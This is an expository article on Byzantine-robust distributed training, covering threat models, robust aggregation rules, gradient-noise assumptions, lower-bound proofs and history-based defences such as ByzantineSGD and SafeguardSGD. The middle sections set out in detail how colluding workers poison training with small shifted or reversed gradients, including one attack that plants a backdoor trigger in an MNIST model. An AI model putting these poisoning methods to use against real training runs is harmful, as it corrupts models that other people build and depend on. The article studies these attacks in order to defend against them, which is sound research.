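# Using Training History to Resist Byzantine Workers, and the Noise Conditions This Requires

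## Distributed training, dishonest workers and gradient noise

Training a machine learning model means adjusting its parameters, often millions or billions of numbers, to reduce a loss function, which measures the model's errors on data. Each step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient, or slope, of the loss function from a small random sample of the data (a mini-batch) and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. When the model or the dataset is too large for one computer, engineers divide the work among many. Usually, one server holds the parameters and n workers compute gradients for it. In federated learning, a variant of this setup, the workers are phones or computers belonging to the people who own the data.

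Some of these workers will fail. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) list crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and unreliable communication channels, and add that personal devices may also be subject to malicious and coordinated attacks. The worst case is a Byzantine worker, which may send arbitrary messages to the server, through fault or malice, possibly in collusion with others. The term comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and two co-authors about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. An honest worker follows the protocol and sends what it computed.

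### One round of training

At the start of round t the server sends the current parameter vector x_t to every worker. Worker i draws a mini-batch and returns a stochastic gradient

g_i = ∇f(x_t) + u_i

where ∇f(x_t) is the true gradient and u_i is the gradient noise, the error that comes from looking at a sample instead of all the data. The noise has mean zero and is independent from worker to worker. (This supposes that all workers sample from the same data; where their data differ, honest gradients disagree even without noise.) The server averages the n messages, multiplies the average by a learning rate γ, and subtracts the result from x_t to get x_{t+1}. Averaging pays off statistically: if each worker's noise has variance σ², the noise in the average has variance σ²/n.

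The same average lets a single worker control the step. Suppose there are three workers, one parameter and a true slope of 2. The honest workers send 1.9 and 2.1, and the third sends −10. The average is −2, so the server takes a step of the right length in the wrong direction. With n workers, the attacker can make the average equal any number U by sending nU minus the sum of the other messages, which here is 3 × (−2) − 4 = −10. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that the same is true of every linear combination with fixed non-zero weights, so tuning the weights in advance does not prevent the attack.

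A false value of −10 is easy to spot beside 1.9 and 2.1, but Yin and colleagues warn that moderate false values are hard to detect and can still do significant damage, even when few machines send them.

### What the attackers know and can do

Most work in the field uses the same threat model, with small variations. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) gives a typical version, in which at least (1 − δ)n workers are honest, the Byzantine workers have access to everything the honest ones compute, and the set of Byzantine workers stays the same throughout training. *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018) specifies that a Byzantine message may depend on every worker's gradients up to and including the current round, so the attackers can see the honest gradients and coordinate before they respond. They cannot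 predict which samples the honest workers will draw next, and the server is reliable.

The assumption that attackers can see what the other phones send is pessimistic, because a compromised phone rarely would. The reason for adopting it is that a guarantee against such attackers also covers weaker ones.

The server has no list of Byzantine workers, only an upper bound δ on their share, which must be below one half. At one half no method works, because if half the workers send one value and half send another, either half could be the honest one, even with no noise. In practice nobody can measure δ directly, so an operator has to guess it and leave a margin for error.

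The fixed set deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a worker's earlier messages are evidence about its later ones only if its label always refers to the same machine.

### Four basic rules

The standard defence replaces the average with a robust aggregation rule. Four rules recur throughout the literature, and all are memoryless, meaning they use only the current round's messages. Suppose four honest workers send 1.7, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.4, which average 2.0, and one Byzantine worker sends −10.

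- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter's gradient separately. Here it gives 1.9.
- The coordinate-wise trimmed mean discards the δn largest and δn smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest, which gives 1.87.
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the messages. With a single parameter it coincides with the ordinary median, 1.9; with several parameters it generally differs from the coordinate-wise one.
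- Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, scores each message by its summed squared distance to its n − δn − 2 nearest neighbours and outputs the message with the lowest score, again 1.9.

Krum uses only each message's near neighbours because two colluding workers can defeat the simpler rule of choosing the message with the smallest summed squared distance to all the others. One worker sends an enormous vector, which drags the average of all messages far from the honest ones, and the other sends exactly that average. The average always minimises the summed squared distance, so the simpler rule selects the second worker's message. Krum resists this attack but needs 2δn + 2 < n, and its computation grows with n² because it compares every pair of messages.

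### How much error one aggregation must allow

None of the four rules returned the honest average of 2.0. What a good rule can offer is an error that the spread of the honest messages controls. Karimireddy and colleagues turn this into a definition. Let the honest messages be independent, with expected squared distance E‖x_i − x_j‖² ≤ ρ² between any two of them, and let x̄ be their average. A rule is robust if its output x̂ satisfies

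E‖x̂ − x̄‖² ≤ cδρ²

for some constant c and every δ up to a breakdown point no higher than one half. For stochastic gradients at the same parameters, with variance at most σ², ρ² is at most 2σ². The permitted error vanishes when there are no Byzantine workers, and also when the honest workers all agree.

A second version uses no probability. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) require that, for any n vectors and any subset S containing (1 − δ)n of them, the squared distance between the output and the average of S is at most κ times the variance within S. The bound must hold for every such subset because the server cannot tell which one is honest. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) describe this (δ, κ)-robustness as the currently accepted notion. Both papers write it with the number of Byzantine workers, f = δn, instead of δ.

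The coefficient κ allows comparisons between rules. At δ = 0.1, the bounds of Allouah and colleagues put κ at no more than about 0.84 for the trimmed mean and 5.1 for either median, while Bareilles and colleagues tightened the bound for Krum to about 6.6. The true values may be lower. Even so, Krum has a weakness, because its κ does not shrink towards zero as Byzantine workers become rare. Krum returns one worker's message, with all of that worker's noise, even when nobody is attacking.

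No rule can beat an error of order δρ² under these conditions. Karimireddy and colleagues prove this by constructing two situations in which the server receives the same messages but the right answers differ.

1. Every worker is honest. Each sends ρ/√δ with probability δ/2 and 0 otherwise. With 100 workers, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, about five workers send 3.16, the rest send 0, and the true mean is 0.158.
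2. Every honest worker sends 0, so the true mean is 0. The Byzantine workers imitate the first situation: as many of them send 3.16 as would have done so there.

The imitation needs about five Byzantine workers on average, and the attackers have ten. Markov's inequality therefore implies that ten are enough at least half the time. When they are, the server receives the same list of numbers in both situations and must give the same answer, although the correct answers lie ρ√δ/2 apart. Its answer must be wrong by at least half that gap in one of the situations. The squared gap is δρ²/4, so the unavoidable error is of order δρ². The printed theorem gives the bound as δρ², but the proof supports only a smaller constant multiple of it. Adding workers does not reduce this error, because the number of attackers grows in proportion.

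A similar argument gives a lower bound on κ. Suppose ten workers, two of them Byzantine, send eight zeros and two ones. If the zeros are the honest messages, their variance is zero and the rule has to output 0. But the honest messages could also be the two ones and six of the zeros, with average 0.25 and variance 0.1875. The output 0 then has a squared error of 0.0625, a third of the variance, so κ is at least 1/3. In general, κ is at least δ/(1 − 2δ).

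A defender can still reduce ρ by making honest messages less noisy, or use messages from more than one round. Attackers can also use many rounds. In a time-coupled attack, they send small false shifts that are each hidden in one round's noise but add up over time.

### Assumptions about gradient noise, from strongest to weakest

The argument with two situations relies on a rare, large honest message, whose size ρ/√δ grows without limit as δ shrinks. If honest messages instead always lie within ρ of a point the server knows, the server can clip every message to that radius and take the plain average. The Byzantine workers can then shift the result by only about δρ, which makes the squared error δ²ρ², as Karimireddy and colleagues note. When 1% of workers are Byzantine, that is a hundred times smaller than δρ². The best possible defence therefore depends on the noise assumption, and a guarantee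 proved under one assumption may fail under a weaker one.

| Assumption | Condition on the noise u | A distribution that meets it | A distribution it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded with certainty | ‖u‖ ≤ V, always | +1 or −1 with equal probability | Gaussian |
| Sub-Gaussian | In any direction, the chance of exceeding t in size is at most 2·exp(−t²/2s²) for some fixed s | Gaussian | Laplace (two-sided exponential) |
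| Finite variance | E‖u‖² ≤ σ² | Density 3x⁻⁴ for x ≥ 1, shifted to mean zero | Density 1.5x^(−2.5) for x ≥ 1, shifted to mean zero |
| Finite h-th moment only, 1 < h < 2 | E‖u‖^h ≤ σ^h | Density 1.5x^(−2.5), for any h below 1.5 | Cauchy, which has no mean |

Alistarh and colleagues make the strongest assumption, that the gradient noise never exceeds a fixed bound V. They defend it as standard in parts of the optimisation literature that limit how fast each sample's loss can change, which also limits the noise. Under this assumption, an honest worker's noise summed over T rounds stays within a multiple of V√T with high probability, so the server can set a threshold that honest workers almost never cross. Karimireddy and colleagues object that the condition is unlikely to hold and rules out even Gaussian noise. A finite dataset does guarantee some V at any given parameters, but one unusual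 training example can make V far larger than the typical noise, and a threshold proportional to V then catches very little dishonest behaviour.

Sub-Gaussian noise can take any value, but extreme values are extremely rare. A Gaussian variable lands more than ten standard deviations from its mean less than once in 10²² draws. Yin and colleagues use two somewhat weaker conditions. For the trimmed mean, they assume sub-exponential noise, which can follow a Laplace distribution but must still have finite moments of every order. For the median, they assume finite variance and bounded absolute skewness, which is the third absolute moment divided by the cube of the standard deviation.

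Both conditions are stronger than finite variance, and *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) shows how much the error grows without them. Under the stronger conditions, the part of the error that Byzantine workers cause is proportional to δ. With only a bound on the variance in each direction, it is proportional to √δ, and for the median and the trimmed mean it is also √d times the best achievable error, where d is the number of parameters (a factor of 1,000 for a model with a million parameters).

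Finite variance has become the usual assumption for gradient noise. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) and *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) both adopt it. Under this assumption, Chebyshev's inequality allows up to 1% of honest messages to lie more than 10σ from the true gradient. A hundred honest workers over 10,000 rounds send a million messages, so the assumption permits as many as 10,000 honest messages that look like attacks.

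In the last row of the table, even the variance may be infinite. If it is, ρ² is infinite too, and the bound cδρ² no longer limits anything. *Can Adaptive Gradient Methods Converge under Heavy-Tailed Noise?* (Liu, 2026) defines heavy-tailed noise by a finite moment of some order between 1 and 2 (the tail index h, written p in the paper), with 2 as the classical case. *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?* (Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues, 2019) presents evidence that such noise is one cause of plain SGD's poor performance on attention models, which include large language models.

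One early assumption doesn't fit into this order, because it compares the noise with the gradient. Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for Krum holds only while the gradient is large relative to the noise. With 20 workers, two of them Byzantine, their formula requires the noise's root-mean-square length to stay below about a seventh of the gradient's length. Larger mini-batches help for a while, but the gradient shrinks towards zero as training approaches a minimum. The noise from a fixed mini-batch size generally doesn't, so the condition tends to fail near the minimum.

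### Symmetry and a single peak

The table covers only how often large noise occurs. Some methods also need the noise to be symmetric around zero or to have a single peak, and neither property implies the other. Noise of +1 or −1 with equal probability is symmetric but has two peaks with nothing between them. The density 3x⁻⁴ for x ≥ 1 has one peak, at x = 1, but is skewed, with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26. Karimireddy and colleagues use both distributions to show that median-like rules can go wrong even with no Byzantine workers.

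Light tails also do not guarantee a convenient shape, such as a single symmetric peak. The two-valued noise meets the strictest condition in the table but has two peaks. The Cauchy distribution fails all four conditions, even though it is symmetric with a single peak.

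## Why judging each round on its own fails

A robust aggregation rule limits how far one round's result can stray from the honest average. In 2019 two groups of researchers published attacks that respect this limit in every round and still ruin the training. Both follow one formula, which *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) sets out. Every Byzantine worker sends the same vector,

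ḡ + λa

where ḡ is an estimate of the average honest gradient, a is a direction and λ sets the size of the shift. The attacks differ in their choice of a.

### Hiding among the honest messages

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack in which Byzantine workers shift each coordinate by a multiple of its standard deviation across honest workers. Attackers who control a representative share of the workers don't need to see the honest messages, because they can compute honest gradients on their own machines and estimate the mean and standard deviation from them. They pick the largest shift that a few honest workers will exceed by chance.

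Suppose 24 of 50 workers are Byzantine. A majority is 26, so the attackers need two honest workers whose values lie beyond their own. Baruch and colleagues treat the noise as Gaussian, so 48/50 of the values fall below a point 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If all 24 attackers send the value at that point and two honest workers send larger ones, the median is the attackers' value. So is the trimmed mean, because it discards the 24 largest and 24 smallest values and averages the middle two.

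This calculation is too optimistic, since the two extra workers must come from the 26 honest ones. A NeurIPS reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* (2019) suggested a formula that counts only honest workers, which lowers the shift from 1.75 to 1.43 standard deviations. The smaller shift raises the chance that at least two of the 26 honest values lie beyond the attackers' value from about 28% to about 60%. The paper's experiments used shifts of 1.5 or less.

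Krum fails for another reason, which is that attackers can lower their scores by all sending the same vector. If the noise has total variance σ², spread evenly over many coordinates, the squared distance between two honest gradients is about 2σ². A vector shifted by one standard deviation in every coordinate is also about 2σ² from each honest gradient, but its distance from the other attackers' copies is zero. With 51 workers, ten of them Byzantine, Krum scores each vector by summing the squared distances to its 39 nearest neighbours, and it selects the vector with the lowest score. An honest worker scores about 78σ² and an attacker about 60σ², so Krum selects an attacker.

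Baruch and colleagues tested this shift on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, with 20% of 51 workers Byzantine. Their model reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. The attack cut that by about two-thirds under Krum, about half under Bulyan (which runs Krum repeatedly and then trims the selected messages), and 45% under a trimmed mean. Plain averaging did best, losing 28%, because the honest majority diluted the shift. But a server can't rely on plain averaging because a single enormous message defeats it.

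An attack can do damage that barely affects accuracy. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the attackers used shifts of about 0.2 standard deviations to plant a backdoor, so that a certain pattern of pixels makes the model give a label of their choice. Under all three robust rules, the backdoor worked on at least 99.9% of test images, while ordinary accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

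The attack depends on honest workers' updates differing enough to hide it. When Baruch and colleagues shifted every worker's update by one standard deviation, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 82.4% on MNIST, and from 59.6% to 20.9% on CIFAR-10, where gradients vary more between workers. The NeurIPS reviewer who suggested the lower shift also objected that testing three models on small datasets was not enough to validate an attack.

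### Pointing the step backwards

The second attack exploits the fact that a vector can be close to the true gradient and still point the wrong way. In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) point out that a small step reduces the loss only if the aggregated vector has a positive inner product with the true gradient, meaning that the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. A robust rule guarantees only that the two vectors are close. The attack therefore gets easier as training shrinks the gradient. If the true gradient has length 1 and the error is at most 0.5, the inner product is always positive, but once the gradient's length falls to 0.1, the same error can make it negative.

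In the formula above, a is now −ḡ, and the attackers send −εḡ for some positive ε. The ε that works best depends on the aggregation rule, and large values work against the median. Suppose three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, which is an honest message but has the wrong sign. The false values are easy to see, but the median ignores how far they are from the others.

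Krum is vulnerable to the opposite attack, in which the false messages lie close to the honest ones and cannot be identified by their size. Suppose the six honest messages are 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with an average of about 0.22, and the three Byzantine messages are all −0.1. Each Byzantine message scores 0.0244 and the best honest one scores 0.0304, so Krum, which picks the message with the lowest score, outputs −0.1.

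With 12 of 25 workers Byzantine, attackers can force the median down to the smallest of the 13 honest values. If the noise is Gaussian, that value is on average about 1.67 standard deviations below the true slope, so the median points the wrong way on average whenever the slope is smaller than about 1.67 standard deviations. Xie and colleagues state a more general theorem for any noise with non-zero variance, with a threshold in this case of the standard deviation divided by √12. The theorem is too general, because a minority of attackers cannot make the median negative if the noise is so skewed that honest values are never negative.

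The CIFAR-10 experiments are consistent with the basic argument. With 12 of 25 workers Byzantine, the median failed for every positive ε tested, and at ε = 0, where attackers send zeros, training stalled. With 11 Byzantine workers, Krum failed at small ε but not at large ε. In both cases nearly half the workers were Byzantine, far more than the first attack requires.

### How small shifts add up

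A shift that is small beside one round's noise matters because it always points the same way. Take a loss with one parameter, f(x) = (μ/2)x², where μ measures how sharply the loss curves. Suppose the attackers leave a bias b in every aggregated gradient. Ignoring the random noise, each step is

x_{t+1} = x_t − γ(μx_t − b)

which moves the parameter away from the minimum at 0 and towards b/μ. With μ = 0.1, b = 0.3 and a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves it by only 0.03, but it ends up at 3, where the loss is 0.45 above its minimum. The flatter the loss, the further the same bias carries the parameter before the true gradient cancels it.

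The same accumulation could expose the attackers. If an honest worker's noise has standard deviation σ in each round, its sum over 100 rounds is typically about 10σ, while a constant shift of 0.3σ adds up to 30σ. A memoryless rule discards this evidence after every round.

*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested a shift of 0.3 standard deviations with four Byzantine workers out of ten. On CIFAR-10, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum ended at 21% to 22% accuracy, compared with 91.7% for training on the honest gradients alone. The paper's method, which adds up each worker's gradients over time, reached about 92%.

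A server could easily spot 24 identical vectors in a single round. Allen-Zhu and colleagues describe the attack as statistically indistinguishable from honest work in any single round, which is too strong if taken literally. The attackers could respond by adding a little random noise to each copy, the server could then look for some other irregularity, and the exchange could continue. A list of defeated rules therefore doesn't settle whether a cleverer memoryless rule would stop the attack.

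### Two problems with the same messages

Karimireddy and colleagues proved a lower bound for every permutation-invariant algorithm, meaning one whose output stays the same even if the workers' labels are reshuffled in every round. All the usual memoryless rules are permutation-invariant. A rule that gave worker 7 extra weight in every round would not be, but the server has no reason to favour worker 7. The bound also applies to some methods with memory, such as a server that averages its own past results without recording which worker sent what.

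The theorem covers T rounds of training with n workers, where δn ≥ 4(1 + log T) and log is the natural logarithm. Under these conditions, for any permutation-invariant algorithm there is a problem on which the expected final loss exceeds the minimum by an amount of order δσ²/μ. The problem is strongly convex with constant μ, meaning that the loss curves upwards at least as sharply as (μ/2)x². Strongly convex problems are normally easy for SGD.

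The proof extends the argument with two situations from one aggregation to a whole training run. Let q = δ/6.

1. In problem A every worker is honest. The loss is (μ/2)x² − Gx with G = σ√q, so the minimum is at G/μ and the true gradient is μx − G. Each worker sends μx − σ/√q with probability q, and μx otherwise. The average of these is μx − G, as it should be, and the variance is σ²(1 − q), which is within the permitted σ².
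2. In problem B the loss is (μ/2)x², with its minimum at 0. Honest workers have no noise and always send μx. Up to δn workers are Byzantine.
3. Let C_t be the number of workers in problem A that send the rare value in round t. In problem B the attackers draw a number with the same distribution, and that many of them send μx − σ/√q. The others send μx. As long as C_t is at most δn, there are enough attackers to do this, and the server receives the same list of messages in both problems, apart from the labels.
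4. On average C_t is qn, a sixth of δn. A Chernoff bound, which limits how often a sum of independent events far exceeds its average, puts the probability that C_t exceeds δn at no more than exp(−5δn/12). The condition on n makes this smaller than 1/(2T). Over all T rounds, then, the attackers have enough workers every time with probability at least one half.
5. When they do, a permutation-invariant algorithm produces the same output x̂ in both problems. Its excess loss is (μ/2)(x̂ − G/μ)² in problem A and (μ/2)x̂² in problem B. Whatever x̂ is, the two add up to at least G²/(4μ). Allowing for the probability of one half, the expected excess loss in at least one of the problems is G²/(16μ) or more, which equals δσ²/(96μ).

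The printed proof ends with a cruder figure, δσ²/(6μ), which is μ times the squared distance between the two minima. This has the same order, but its constant is 16 times larger than step 5 supports. The printed proof also reverses an inequality in step 4, where the threshold for C_t must be at most δn.

### A worked example

Let δ = 0.2, σ² = 1, μ = 0.1 and T = 1,000. The condition requires δn to be at least 31.6, which means n must be at least about 159 workers. With 160 workers, 32 may be Byzantine.

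Then q is 1/30. In problem A each worker sends μx − 5.48 once in 30 rounds on average, and μx the rest of the time. About five workers send the rare value in a typical round, so the 32 attackers in problem B are more than enough. The chance that 32 is too few at least once in 1,000 rounds is below 0.2%.

The minima lie at 1.83 and 0. The best a permutation-invariant algorithm can do is choose the point halfway between them, which has an excess loss of about 0.04 in either problem. The scale in the printed proof, σ²δ/(6μ), is about 0.33. Both figures would be ten times larger with μ = 0.01. With at least 297 workers, the error remains the same even after a million rounds of training.

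### How far the bound reaches

The theorem proves that a bad problem exists for each algorithm, but not that training an image classifier or language model is such a problem. The noise in problem A is deliberately awkward, with rare messages 5.48 standard deviations from the usual one. If the noise is Gaussian, the attackers can hide a shift in the mean of order δσ instead of √δ·σ, and the corresponding floor drops to order δ²σ²/μ. The experiments with the two published attacks are better evidence about real models than the theorem.

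The argument works with fewer workers than the stated condition requires, because the condition comes from a Chernoff bound, which is convenient but loose. With 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, the condition covers only a single round. An exact calculation with the same q shows that five attackers would be enough in more than 85% of runs of 1,000 rounds.

The floor is also proportional to σ², so it falls when honest gradients are less noisy, for example with larger mini-batches, and disappears when there is no noise.

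The most recent refinement keeps σ² but replaces δ with κ, the coefficient in (δ, κ)-robustness. Ruan and colleagues prove that robust SGD without momentum can be left with an expected squared gradient of order κσ²/(1 − κB²), where B measures how much honest workers' gradients differ in proportion to the overall gradient. When all workers sample from the same data, B is zero and this lower bound is of order κσ². It can be much higher than the 2021 bound because κ can be much larger than δ. They also prove a matching upper bound, so an analysis that uses only κ cannot improve the order.

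The new result is also narrower because its proof uses an aggregation rule built to make the largest error that κ allows, in the most harmful direction, in every round. The result therefore limits what anyone can guarantee from κ alone, whereas the older bound applies to every permutation-invariant algorithm. In experiments on MNIST with 17 workers, single-image batches and similar data on every worker, Ruan and colleagues found that standard robust rules without momentum did much worse than plain averaging with momentum, even with no attackers. Adding worker momentum to the same rules closed most of the gap.

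A server that kept a tally for each worker could soon tell the proof's two problems apart, provided each label belongs to the same machine throughout. Over 1,000 rounds of problem A, each of the 160 workers sends the rare value about 33 times. In problem B, 32 workers send it about 167 times each and the other 128 never do. Some record of individual workers is therefore necessary in the worst case, but this doesn't show that any particular record is enough, because attackers who know about the tally can adapt to it.

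## Removing workers whose past gradients drift from the rest

A server can add up each worker's gradients and compare the sums. It cannot count suspicious values as it could in the two-problem example, because real gradients rarely repeat.

If honest noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each round, its sum over t rounds has a standard deviation of √t, while a steady false shift of b adds up to bt. If the server allows a worker's sum to differ from the others by up to 4√t, a shift of 0.3 exceeds this limit once 0.3t > 4√t, which happens after about (4/0.3)² ≈ 178 rounds. A shift of 0.1 stays within the limit for 1,600 rounds.

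Attackers who know the tolerance can stay below it forever, but only by shifting less and less. Over 10,000 rounds their shifts can total at most 400, an average of 0.04 per round. Over a million rounds, the average can be at most 0.004.

For a guarantee, the multiplier 4 must be replaced by one that grows slowly with the number of workers and rounds, because the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the sum of an honest worker's noise eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √t.

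### ByzantineSGD

Alistarh and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm, ByzantineSGD, for convex losses, which have no local minima other than the global one. The server searches within distance D of the starting point x_1 and keeps two running statistics for each worker i:

B_i = Σ g_{i,k}

A_i = Σ ⟨g_{i,k}, x_k − x_1⟩

Here g_{i,k} is the worker's gradient in round k, and the angle brackets denote an inner product. B_i is the plain sum of these gradients and reveals a steady shift, while A_i reveals shifts that change direction as the parameters move. Suppose the model has one parameter, which alternates between 1 above and 1 below its starting value. Attackers who shift the gradient by −0.3 when the parameter is above and by +0.3 when it is below always push it further from that value. Their shifts cancel in B_i, but each one lowers A_i by 0.3.

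These two statistics are enough because of convexity. If x* is the minimum, the excess loss f(x_k) − f(x*) is at most ⟨∇f(x_k), x_k − x*⟩. An error e_k in the gradient therefore does harm only through ⟨e_k, x_k − x*⟩, and the total over all rounds splits into two parts:

Σ⟨e_k, x_k − x*⟩ = Σ⟨e_k, x_k − x_1⟩ + ⟨Σe_k, x_1 − x*⟩

The first part is the error in A_i, and the second is at most D times the error in B_i. An attacker who keeps both statistics close to those of honest workers can do little damage.

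Let V be the bound on the length of the noise, p the accepted probability of failure, and C = ln(16nT/p). In each round, the server does the following.

1. It takes the ordinary median of the A_i.
2. It chooses a reference sum B_med, which can be any worker's B_i that lies within 4V√(TC) of more than half the workers' sums.
3. It chooses a reference for the current gradients in the same way, with radius 2V.
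4. It permanently removes any worker whose A_i is more than 4DV√(TC) from the median, whose B_i is more than 4V√(TC) from B_med, or whose current gradient is more than 4V from the reference gradient.
5. It adds up the remaining workers' gradients, divides by n and takes a step.

The printed threshold for B_i is too tight by a factor of two. If honest sums stay within r of the true sum, any two are within 2r of each other, so every honest worker qualifies as the reference. An attacker may also qualify, but only if its sum is within 2r of some honest sum, and so within 3r of the true sum. An honest worker can therefore be up to 4r from the reference, but the printed rule removes any worker more than 2r away. For example, with a threshold of 4, three honest sums of −0.1, 0 and 0.1, and two attackers at 4, the server may choose an attacker as the reference and remove the honest worker at −0.1.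 Doubling the threshold fixes the argument and changes only the constants.

### The price of Byzantine workers

ByzantineSGD brings the loss within ε of its minimum, with probability at least 1 − p, after a number of rounds of order

1/ε + 1/(nε²) + δ²/ε²

leaving aside logarithms and factors that depend on the loss, V and D. (The paper writes α for δ.) Ordinary SGD with n honest workers already needs the first two terms, so δ²/ε² is the price of the attackers. With 100 workers and δ = 0.1, the last two terms are equal and attackers roughly double the training time. With δ = 0.2, their term is four times the honest one. Adding workers shrinks only the middle term, so it stops helping much once n exceeds 1/δ², which is 100 workers at δ = 0.1.

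Alistarh and colleagues also proved that no method can avoid the δ²/ε² term, even one that uses the full training history. Their example has one parameter between −D and D and a linear loss with slope ε/D or −ε/D. An algorithm that gets the sign wrong ends at least ε above the minimum loss. Each honest gradient is the slope plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation V, so averaging one worker's gradients over T rounds estimates the slope to within about V/√T. If the gap between the two slopes is below roughly δV/√T, the distribution of honest workers' records changes by only a fraction of order δ from one slope to the other. The Byzantine workers can supply records that make up the difference, so the server receives the same mixture either way. Telling the slopes apart therefore takes at least on the order of δ²V²D²/ε² rounds.

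The theorem covers δ below 0.1 and uses Gaussian noise, which the algorithm's assumption excludes. Alistarh and colleagues point out that this mismatch introduces only a logarithmic factor, because Gaussian noise rarely goes far beyond V.

The orders match only up to large constants. With 100 workers, 10,000 rounds and p = 0.01, C is about 21 and the printed threshold for B_i is about 1,840V. A steady shift of 0.3V takes about 6,140 rounds to reach that threshold, and would go undetected for the whole run if the threshold were doubled. The threshold is also as loose in the first round as in the last.

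Allen-Zhu and colleagues exploited this looseness when they ran ByzantineSGD on a neural network, whose loss is not convex. Four of the ten workers were attackers. They behaved honestly for most of the training and used their whole allowance in five consecutive passes over the data (epochs) by multiplying their gradients by −5. When the attack began in the first 75 epochs, the network's weights overflowed within one epoch. When it began late in training, accuracy on ten classes fell to 11% within two epochs and never recovered above 40%. In explaining the attack, they discuss the running sum but not the check on each round's gradient, which might have caught the attackers if V was small.

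### SafeguardSGD: shorter memories for non-convex losses

SafeguardSGD, the algorithm of Allen-Zhu and colleagues, replaces statistics kept over the whole run with sums over two windows, a short one of T_0 rounds and a long one of T_1 rounds. The server resets each sum to zero at the end of its window, so attackers cannot accumulate unused room for deviation for long. Before adding a gradient to the sums, the server divides it by the number of workers it currently trusts.

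Vectors have no natural order, so the server again needs a substitute for the median. As its reference, it picks a trusted worker whose sum lies within a threshold of more than half of all workers' sums. It then removes any worker whose sum is more than twice that threshold from the reference. In the proof, with V = 1, honest sums stay within r = 4√(tC)/n of the true sum after t rounds, and the threshold is 2r. (One lemma in the paper omits the division by n, but its proof includes it.) By the same reasoning as before, the reference is within 3r of the true sum and a surviving attacker is within 4r of the reference, so the attacker is at most 7r from the true sum. Together, δn attackers contribute at most 28δ√(tC), which grows only like √t.

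A small total does not by itself make attackers harmless. They could push against the gradient while it is large and compensate when it is small. SafeguardSGD limits this by keeping the short window to about 1/γ rounds, where γ is the learning rate, so that the gradient has little time to change. Part of the remaining change comes from the attackers' own earlier shifts, which moved the parameters. In the simplest case, the harm from this is proportional to the sum of the products ⟨e_k, e_t⟩ over all pairs of rounds, and

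Σ_{k<t} ⟨e_k, e_t⟩ = ½(‖Σe_t‖² − Σ‖e_t‖²)

This can't exceed half of ‖Σe_t‖², which the removal rule keeps small. Attackers therefore gain little by timing their shifts, and the server no longer needs A_i.

With one window, the algorithm reaches gradients of length ε or less after a number of rounds of order (δ² + 1/n)/ε⁴. The second, longer window is for the harder goal of escaping saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still curves downwards in some direction. To escape them, the server also adds a little Gaussian noise to each step. The bound on the number of rounds then grows by a factor of d, the number of parameters, which gives it little practical value for a model with millions of parameters.

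### Tests on CIFAR-10

Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested their method by training ResNet-20, a small image classifier, with ten workers, four of them Byzantine. They used windows of one and six epochs. The target was 91.7% accuracy, the result of training on honest gradients alone. They compared their method with the two medians, Krum, and Zeno. In Zeno, the server tests each gradient on a few examples of its own and keeps the gradients that reduce the loss most.

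| What the Byzantine workers send | SafeguardSGD, two windows | Best rival | Attackers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient shifted by 0.3 standard deviations (the variance attack) | 91.75% | 33.42% (Zeno) | All 4 |
| Negative gradient | 92.08% | 59.65% (geometric median) | All 4 |
| Gradient from wrongly labelled images | 92.44% | 91.66% (Zeno) | None |
| Gradient from 1,000 iterations earlier | 91.42% | 77.27% (Zeno) | None |
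| Negative gradient times 0.6 | 89.26% | 74.46% (Zeno) | None |
| Negative gradient times 0.7 | 92.08% | 33.36% (Zeno) | 1, 2 and 4 in three runs |

Under the variance attack, the small shift from *A Little Is Enough*, the honest workers' sums were between 5.3 and 6.3 apart after 100 iterations, while every attacker's sum was at least 12.5 from any honest one. The server removed all four attackers within 150 iterations. On CIFAR-100, SafeguardSGD reached 67.95% accuracy under this attack, while the best rival reached 10.87%.

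SafeguardSGD was compared with weaker baselines than it could have been. Four attackers out of ten are more than Krum can tolerate, although even with three it scored only 22.4% under the variance attack. The tests restricted the geometric median to one of the ten workers' messages, so it carried that worker's full noise. Plain averaging scored 81.4% against negative gradients, better than every robust baseline. Part of SafeguardSGD's advantage therefore comes from averaging all the workers it trusts. The comparison also left out robust rules with worker momentum.

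Allen-Zhu and colleagues designed the last two attacks in the table against their own method. At a scale of 0.6, the attackers stayed just inside the thresholds and the server removed no workers. Six true gradients and four multiplied by −0.6 average to 0.36 times the true gradient, so the step still pointed the right way but was much shorter. This lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8 on CIFAR-100. At a scale of 0.7, the server caught some attackers, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 recovered. Worse attacks may exist, since the tests cover only two scales of one kind of attack.

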